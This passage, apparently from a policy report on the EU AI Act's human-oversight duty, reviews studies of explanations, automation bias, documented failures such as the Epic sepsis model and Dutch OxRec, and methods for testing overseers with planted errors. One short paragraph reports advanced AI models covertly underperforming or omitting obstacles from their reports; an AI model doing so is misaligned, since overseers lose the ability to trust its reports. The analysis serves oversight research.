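If understanding how a model works helped overseers catch its errors, it should help most when the model is simple enough to show in full on a screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a short formula. The formula added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its price estimates.

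The formula clearly overvalued extra bathrooms, pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. Yet participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price for such an apartment than participants who could not. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and the second, with 750 people and prices scaled down to normal American levels.

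In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. These results support using the "unusual application" label and having officers decide before they see the score.

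The participants were laypeople working online, and the finding comes from a few odd apartments, so it may not apply to professionals. Transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read its formula. A provider's testers, who have time to look for weaknesses, may therefore gain more from a readable model than an officer with an applicant on the phone.

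### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

Opaque models need post hoc explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these explanations reveal a hidden shortcut. The researchers deliberately trained defective image models. For example, in hand X-rays used to estimate age, they added a hospital tag to the images of everyone who had not reached puberty. A model counted as defective if adding such a signal to other images changed its answer more than 85% of the time.

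When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, heatmaps highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, and they worked poorly for a less visible shortcut, a blurred background. None of the methods conclusively exposed a shortcut that the person looking did not already suspect.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). "Warned" participants had been told about possible shortcuts.

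| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliance on named concepts, such as "stripes" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the defective model, and that only concept scores led warned participants to reject it. The medians suggest that heatmaps and concept scores may have helped unwarned participants a little, because those who saw them were less favourable towards the defective model than the sound one. But their median rating for the defective model was 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a hospital that is undecided about a defective product might still buy it.

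*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result, arguing that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and an explanation can contain the information needed to find a shortcut without a busy person noticing it.

Clinicians missed AI models' use of irrelevant information even when heatmaps showed it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which could show that the model was using something irrelevant, such as low bone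 density.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. A normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. With the biased models, the heatmaps' benefit of about two points could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore help moderately, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point drop.

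### Explanations that people can check

The best contrary evidence comes from a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers each inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists each inspect 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group in each study also saw heatmaps. The values in the last column are approximate because they were calculated from the reported averages, using the sensitivity formula from the previous section.

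| Group | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct predictions overruled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 |

The heatmaps made the factory workers much better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones. The radiologists also became more accurate overall, mainly because they accepted more of the correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones.

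*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites this study as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians overrule wrong predictions. In the study, heatmaps helped the factory workers do this but did not help the radiologists.

The workers probably did so well because they could check the heatmap. They had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could compare the two and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist can't make this comparison because there is no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion.

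Other recent results fit this explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with AI answers that were wrong 40% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the correct one 27.5% of the time. Adding a written explanation from a language model raised this to 47.5%, and people also accepted more of the AI's correct answers.

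In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but people were more confident. A reader can check a written argument against the question line by line, which is harder with an explanation of a visual pattern. The groups were small, with 20 people per condition in the logic experiment and 27 people in the puzzle experiment. The experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

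*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that explanations based on relevant parts of the evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice. Earlier studies had found that summaries written to sound like human reasoning could mislead people. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, found that one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not the logic of the overall classification.

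Explanations that people cannot check seem mostly to make them agree with the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overrode only about two fifths of the wrong advice with or without explanations. Showing participants that the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details agreed also made them follow its advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that this agreement did not indicate accuracy.

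In medicine as a whole, the results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of explanations. Five found that clinicians performed better with explanations, six found no effect and two found that clinicians performed worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and when the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

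### Why a wrong output can have a convincing explanation

Suppose a broken data feed gives the credit-scoring system a debt figure of zero for an applicant who owes €40,000. The system recommends approval and lists low debt as the main reason. This explanation accurately describes what the model did, and low debt is a sensible reason to approve a loan. The officer would need to compare the debt figure with another record to discover the error.

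Other explanations leave out the step where the model went wrong. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a Siberian husky produced almost the same heatmap for "husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the "husky" heatmap would think the model had recognised the dog for good reasons.

An explanation can also misdescribe the model. Many methods build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, and Rudin points out that the two can reach the same answers from different information. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. An imitation might use race instead, leading a judge to conclude wrongly that the original model did so.

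People often judge an explanation by whether it sounds reasonable, which can be a poor test. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, acknowledge a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

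Language models can easily produce persuasive explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed AI predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutrally worded explanation, though the most aggressively persuasive versions worked less well. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a much better test for point (a) than asking users whether they found the explanation helpful.

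Recent advanced models do not always report when they have done poor work or met obstacles. OpenAI described examples of both kinds of omission in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin's answer to these problems is to stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones, whose calculations people can follow directly. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as a model with only three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

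- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A judge who reads these rules can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but judges would have to learn this from a manual, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it. The simple model also requires fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

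Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different methods on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors significantly improved the predictions.

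Ordinary testing can also miss faults that a readable model would expose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a defective model can score highly.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that a similar rule would leave opaque models with almost no role in such decisions. The Act contains no such rule, and adopting one would not guarantee that overseers noticed more errors. In the apartment experiments, people shown a readable model still missed its mistake. Interpretable models can learn shortcuts too, as *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out, but people can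 identify and remove the irrelevant concepts.

### The case for overseeing opaque models

The opposing view is that overseers need reliable evidence about a system's behaviour, which they can have without understanding its calculations. Hatherley and colleagues argue that information about a system's reliability can justify a clinician's decision to accept or override its output. They add that we rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. *An Exploratory Study*, a small 2026 test of language models on medical images, recommends checking a system on the population it will serve, testing subgroups chosen in advance and monitoring it after release.

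This position is strongest for scans and free text, where interpretable models are harder to build. If an opaque model misses fewer cancers, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths. Providers can also reduce the harm from its errors without explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld predictions likely to mislead clinicians. Among 259 clinicians, withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

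Testing is weak at catching failures that no test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared only during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a good reason to start with a small group of users, because the existing tests alone would not have prevented a wider release.

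### What would settle the dispute

The choice depends on two numbers: how often each system is wrong, and how many of its errors people catch. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and overseers catch a share *h* of those errors, the share of cases that end in an uncaught error is

*e* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose an opaque credit-scoring system is wrong 5% of the time and officers catch 40% of its errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 3% of cases. An interpretable system that is wrong 6% of the time leaves fewer uncaught errors only if officers catch more than half of its errors. If it is wrong 10% of the time, they must catch more than 70%. A full comparison would also count the correct outputs that officers wrongly overrule, and give more weight to more harmful errors.

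Rudin's second, milder proposal would help to supply *e* by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A credit-scoring provider could do this fairly cheaply, and if the difference in accuracy were tiny, the opaque model would be hard to justify. For chest X-rays, the difference might be large enough to justify it.

Measuring *h* requires an experiment in which real overseers use the best system of each kind, with planted faults they haven't been warned about. These should include shortcuts and broken inputs as well as ordinary mistakes. The experiment should also measure how many faults the provider's engineers find before release, since a readable model may help most at that stage. None of the experiments in this section compared the best systems of each kind. They mostly varied what people saw alongside a prediction,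 so they provide better evidence on whether to add an explanation than on which model to buy.

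## Who found the failures in real deployments?

In a real deployment, nobody knows in advance whether there are errors to find, unlike in an experiment, where researchers plant errors and count how many the participants find. The table compares four documented failures. Two involve the same American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and two involve Dutch public bodies.

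| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed | From what signal | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in Michigan, 2020 | Alerts surged during the pandemic | Nurses, then a governance committee | The number of alerts | Three to four weeks |
| The same sepsis model, 2018–2021 | It missed most patients with sepsis | University researchers | Predictions compared with patient records | About three years |
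| Welfare screening in Amsterdam, 2023 | It flagged too many people, and some groups more than others | The city's project team | Wrongly flagged applicants, counted by group | Months |
| Dutch probation service, 2018–2025 | The software used the wrong formulas | Government inspectors | Program code compared with the published formula | Seven years |

### A surge of alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software. The model regularly updates each patient's sepsis risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that they were getting too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

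The surge also happened outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain the higher percentage, but not the 43% rise in the total number of alerts, because cancelling operations can only remove alerts.

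It is less certain that the alerts had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a form of concept drift. One of these researchers chairs the committee that switched the model off, so they know the case well but are also describing a colleague's decision. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, so pausing them was defensible whether or not accuracy had fallen.

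The kind of information that point (a) requires would have helped a little. A hospital that knew its usual alert rate was 9% could have seen the rise on a dashboard. Across the 24 hospitals, the rate reached 11% in the second week and 15% in the third, so a dashboard might have given a warning a week or two before Michigan's pause. The nurses noticed nearly as quickly because every extra alert gave them extra work.

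Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, and that the committee track accuracy and changes in the patient population. Clinicians who report a concern should also hear back, because they may stop reporting if nothing seems to happen.

### Missed patients

The same model had a worse problem before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its predictions with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUROC was 63% (50% is no better than guessing), "substantially worse" than its developer had reported.

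*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a later review, reports that the model in the study missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Another later review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, reports that only 12% of the alerts were right. In 1,000 typical hospital stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 180 patients, roughly 22 of whom had sepsis, and missed about 48 others who had it.

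Hundreds of hospitals were using this model. Staff could easily overlook the patients it missed, because without an alert they had no reason to think about the model. Some correct alerts may also have made it look better than it was. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could flag a patient whose doctor already suspected an infection and would learn nothing from the alert.

Epic, the developer, had published accuracy figures based on a definition of sepsis that used billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. A provider should therefore state in its instructions for use what it counted as a correct answer, because a hospital can't otherwise compare the provider's figure with its own.

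Even an accurate performance figure from one hospital may not apply to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version of the sepsis model found AUROCs from 47% to 83%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems.

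| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the results roughly matched the developer's own figures of 83–86%. But catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

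The developer also disclosed that the new version's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and the accuracy figures exclude them. Point (a) calls for this kind of warning, because a nurse who knows about it can avoid treating a low early score as reassurance.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first, four years after researchers published its weaknesses. The model also still sent too many alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

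### Bias that appeared in a live trial

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand applicants' bank statements and visit their homes, so wrongly selecting someone can harm them. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It chose a type of model that people can read, gave it 15 inputs, and left out gender, age and nationality.

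The first test used past applications and had no consequences for applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team changed the weights of cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. The City of Amsterdam then listed more equal treatment as an advantage in Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

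In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications with errors. The city announced in November that it was ending the pilot.

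The team found this bias by counting the wrongly flagged people in each group after investigators had checked the applications. A caseworker reading one file could not have seen it. But chance may explain part of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Stopping was still reasonable, because the city could not show that the model was fair, and the model had little benefit to set against the risk.

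Nobody seems to have predicted the reversal from the model's design, although the design was readable. The excess of flags was easier to foresee. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city therefore set the threshold too low. If a provider stated both percentages in its instructions, an overseer would have reason to expect too many flags.

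Journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had left out of its bias analysis, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had not identified these faults, but it had doubted the project's value before the pilot gave others reason to.

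After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Seven years with the wrong formulas

The Dutch probation service uses OxRec, a formula developed at Oxford University, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. Probation officers consider the result when they advise prosecutors and courts. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reports that the service had never used the formula correctly since introducing it in 2018.

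The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who were not in prison. It also gave drug problems the wrong weight. By design, it treated everyone as free of serious mental illness, because officers had no way to enter such a condition. The inspectors found the software errors in 2025 by examining the program's code, design documents and version history.

They estimated from computer simulations that these problems put about 21% of people in the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14% too low and 7% too high) and about 6% for violent reoffending. The simulations covered possible combinations of answers instead of actual cases, so the true shares may differ. The Inspectorate did not examine how the errors affected advice or sentences.

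Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. This agreement alone does not prove over-reliance, since the result was often in the right category. But a training podcast had told officers that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss. The software also prompted them to enter their judgement immediately after showing them the score, and nobody had properly taught them in which cases the score was less reliable.

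Better training would probably not have helped officers notice the swapped formulas. When OxRec underestimated the risk of general reoffending, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, and no officer can tell from an interview that someone's risk is 39% instead of 34%. A technician could have found the problem by recalculating a single case, because the correct formula is public and every probability was wrong. If the service had received a few worked examples with the correct scores, it could have run them through the software before anyone used it.

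From 2020, the service could also have compared OxRec's first predictions with actual reoffending. That year, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided that there was no discrimination and did not investigate further. A thorough review then might have found the software errors five years earlier. The service has since paused OxRec while it makes improvements.

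The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. The service had not prepared for this because it believed that OxRec was not AI, on the grounds that it does not keep learning.

### What four published cases can show

The people using the system reported the failure only in the Michigan case, where it interrupted their work. The other failures were missing alerts, differences between groups or errors of a few percentage points. Finding them meant comparing many outputs with what happened afterwards, or checking the code against the formula, which is a job for a risk manager or an analyst.

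These cases provide little evidence about complex, opaque models. Smart Check and OxRec were readable, and the first sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula, though proprietary. Their problems came from how people had chosen the data, defined success or installed the software. Readability did not ensure that anyone checked a model, but it helped the Dutch inspectors once they looked.

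Outsiders may not find most failures, even if they account for most of the published cases. Suppose 100 systems fail. Staff catch 70 of the failures within days, outsiders find 10, and nobody notices the other 20. If staff publish two of their cases and outsiders publish eight of theirs, outsiders account for 80% of the published cases but only 12.5% of the discoveries.

Organisations that look for problems, or let others look, are also more likely to have failures on record. Amsterdam tested for bias and gave journalists its model and results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Until journalists investigated, a city like Rotterdam could have looked better than Amsterdam.

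A selected sample can still show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. In the OxRec case, a basic error survived seven years of daily use by trained professionals.

Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to send incident reports to authorities. These reports could make the sample less selective, because they should include failures that nobody would choose to publish. They would be most useful if providers recorded when each failure began, who first noticed it and when, and what alerted them. Authorities could then publish figures on how often overseers are the first to notice a failure and how long they take.

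The reports will also have gaps, because the duty covers only serious incidents. A surge of false alarms that only wastes nurses' time might not qualify. A missed case of sepsis could end in death, but the hospital would have to link the death to the missing alert before reporting it. Nobody could have reported the OxRec errors before 2025, because nobody knew about them. To estimate how many such failures remain hidden, authorities would have to inspect a random sample of systems, including some that nobody has complained about.

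## How could anyone check that a system meets the duty?

An authority that inspected a random sample of systems would need a way to decide whether overseers can notice each system's failures. The Act specifies who must check this and which documents they see, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

### Who checks, and what they see

For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring and recruitment tools, the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires providers to check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, sets out the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process,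 but it doesn't have to watch anyone use the system.

Notified bodies, independent organisations that member states have authorised to assess products, check two other groups of systems. The first group is biometric systems such as facial recognition. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, so for now they must go to a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The second group is products such as the surgical robot, for which product law already requires an outside check.

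Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It also conducts periodic audits, which the European Parliament and Council extended to regulated products in 2026.

Market surveillance authorities usually get involved after a system is sold, when they can demand the provider's documentation and data. *Article 77* of the Act lets a public body that protects fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing if the documentation isn't enough to tell whether someone's rights were infringed. But the testing is done "through technical means", which may not include an experiment on whether credit officers notice the system's mistakes.

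All of these checks start from the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures, the system's capabilities and limitations, signed test reports and the plan for monitoring after sale. A provider could meet much of this requirement by describing its dashboard, but the documentation must also include the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements". Human oversight is one of those requirements, so the documentation is arguably incomplete if the provider has never measured whether overseers notice failures.

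The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the rest of Annex III. In doing so, it would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm, and nobody can judge that for point (a) without measurements.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had suitable training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers work with the system, and record whether the overseers detect its errors and override them correctly.

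A checklist costs little and any auditor can use it, but a company can tick every box even if its overseers don't notice when the system fails. It is also hard to know how much the list should cover. Besides training, it might include the overseers' skills, the length of their shifts and many finer details.

Experiments measure whether overseers can understand a system and detect its failures, as the law requires, but they cost more and need people who know how to run studies with human participants. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether a company must repeat the experiments after every software update or change of staff. For some failures, such as unfair scores, there is also no agreed right answer to test against.

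In a position paper without data of its own, Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and then no experiment would follow. The Dutch probation service, for example, could have ticked a box for training by pointing to the podcast that told officers to distrust their own judgement. It would be safer to choose which systems need an experiment based on the harm they could cause.

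### A test with planted errors

Suppose the provider of the credit-scoring system wants to know whether officers can catch its mistakes. It could proceed like this:

1. It lists the failures that matter most, such as an income with an extra zero or debts that a broken feed has set to zero. It adds some that the instructions for use don't mention, because otherwise the test might only show that officers remember the manual.
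2. It recruits credit officers from several lenders and gives them the usual instructions and training. Its own engineers know the system too well to take part. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, together with future deployers.
3. It takes 600 old applications, removes the names and plants an error in 30 of them. Experienced assessors check the other 570, since an officer who spots a genuine mistake there should not get a false alarm for it.
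4. It writes down the pass marks before anyone starts, say a hit rate of at least 80% and a false alarm rate of at most 10%. It also defines a hit. An officer who rejects an altered file because they dislike florists has not found the error, so officers must give a reason.
5. The officers work at their normal pace, on the normal screen, with the normal interruptions. They know it is a test but not how many errors to expect.
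6. A second group of officers gets the same files without the system's warning labels. If both groups miss the same errors, the labels are not helping.

The sound cases are essential. Without them, an officer could score 100% by rejecting everything.

This test covers only the failures that an officer can see in a single file. The risk manager needs a separate test, for which the provider could prepare 24 dashboards and put a fault in half of them. One faulty dashboard might show the system rejecting twice as many people with foreign credit histories as before. The provider counts how many faults the risk manager reports, how many weeks of data it takes to find them, and how often the risk manager reports a fault in a sound dashboard. This second test is much quicker to run, and it covers the type of failure that went unnoticed for years in the sepsis and probation cases.

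### What 30 errors can show

If the officers find 24 of the 30 errors, their hit rate is 80%, exactly the pass mark. But with a sample this small, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62.7% to 90.5% (the 95% confidence interval). Officers whose true rate is only 70% would still find 24 or more errors about one time in six.

The provider could be stricter and require the whole interval to lie above 80%. The officers would then have to find at least 29 of the 30 errors, and officers who really catch 90% of errors would do so only 18% of the time.

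Testing with more errors narrows the interval. If officers find 240 of 300, it runs from 75% to 84%. But that calculation assumes every judgement is independent, and they aren't when ten officers judge 30 errors each. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between officers, the 300 judgements give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, because 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77, and the interval widens to between 70% and 87%.

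The estimate of the false alarm rate is more precise because so many of the files are sound. If officers wrongly reject 57 of these 570 files, the rate is 10%, with an interval from about 8% to 13%.

A realistic test has to be long because real errors are rare. The table shows how many files officers must read to encounter 30 errors, and how long that takes at ten minutes per file.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Files needed | Officers' time |
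|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 600 | 100 hours |
| 1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The ten-hour test in the first row would make the officers look better than they are at work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A provider will still be tempted to use it. At €40 an hour, the 100-hour test costs €4,000 in officers' time, plus the fee of someone who can design it. Most software companies can afford that, but the 5,000-hour test would cost €200,000.

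Lenders could share the work. If 20 officers at one lender each spend an hour a month judging six test files, that lender covers 120 files. At a 5% error rate, those files would include six errors. Fifty such lenders would give the provider results on 300 errors every month.

### Planting errors in live work

The easiest realistic test would hide errors in the applications that officers are already handling, but any error they missed could hurt an applicant. If a lender altered the scores of 30 real applicants and its officers caught 80% of the errors, the test could leave six people with a wrong decision.

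In its guide to human oversight, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. The provider supplies the mode, which must work only in test environments, and the deployer uses it before launch and later for training. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, an official has to spot an amount of social aid that does not fit a family's income and needs.

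This is a good idea, but the guide leaves out most of what would make it a test of compliance. AESIA does not specify a number of errors, a realistic error rate or a pass mark. Its list of documents to keep includes manuals that describe the forced-error mode, but not the results of using it, so a deployer whose staff missed every error could still have all the listed documents. AESIA also links the measure to automation bias under point (b) and not to point (a), although a doctor who accepts the wrong dose has both relied too much on the machine and failed to detect a failure.

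AESIA's ban on live use is stricter than necessary for some systems. A lender could add invented applicants to the real queue, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If an officer missed the system's error on an invented applicant, no real applicant would lose a loan, though the lender would have to block any payment. The invented files would still take officers' time away from real applicants, so the lender could add only a few. This method is not safe for an insulin pump attached to a patient.

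To protect the officers too, the lender should tell them that it plants cases, but not which ones, and should not punish individuals for a few misses. Fear of punishment would probably make them reject more of the system's sound outputs. Knowing about the planted cases may make officers more alert than usual, which would inflate the hit rate. But if the lender keeps planting cases all year, the extra alertness becomes part of how it oversees the system.

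A technical standard may eventually cover some of this. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause called "Testing for automation bias". CEN/CENELEC's contents list shows that the next clause starts on the same page, so this one is less than a page long and can hardly contain a detailed procedure. The British standards body BSI's page on the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as not specific to any sector. A credit-scoring provider will therefore probably have to decide for itself how many errors to plant and how rare they should be.

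### Is the ability to oversee invisible?

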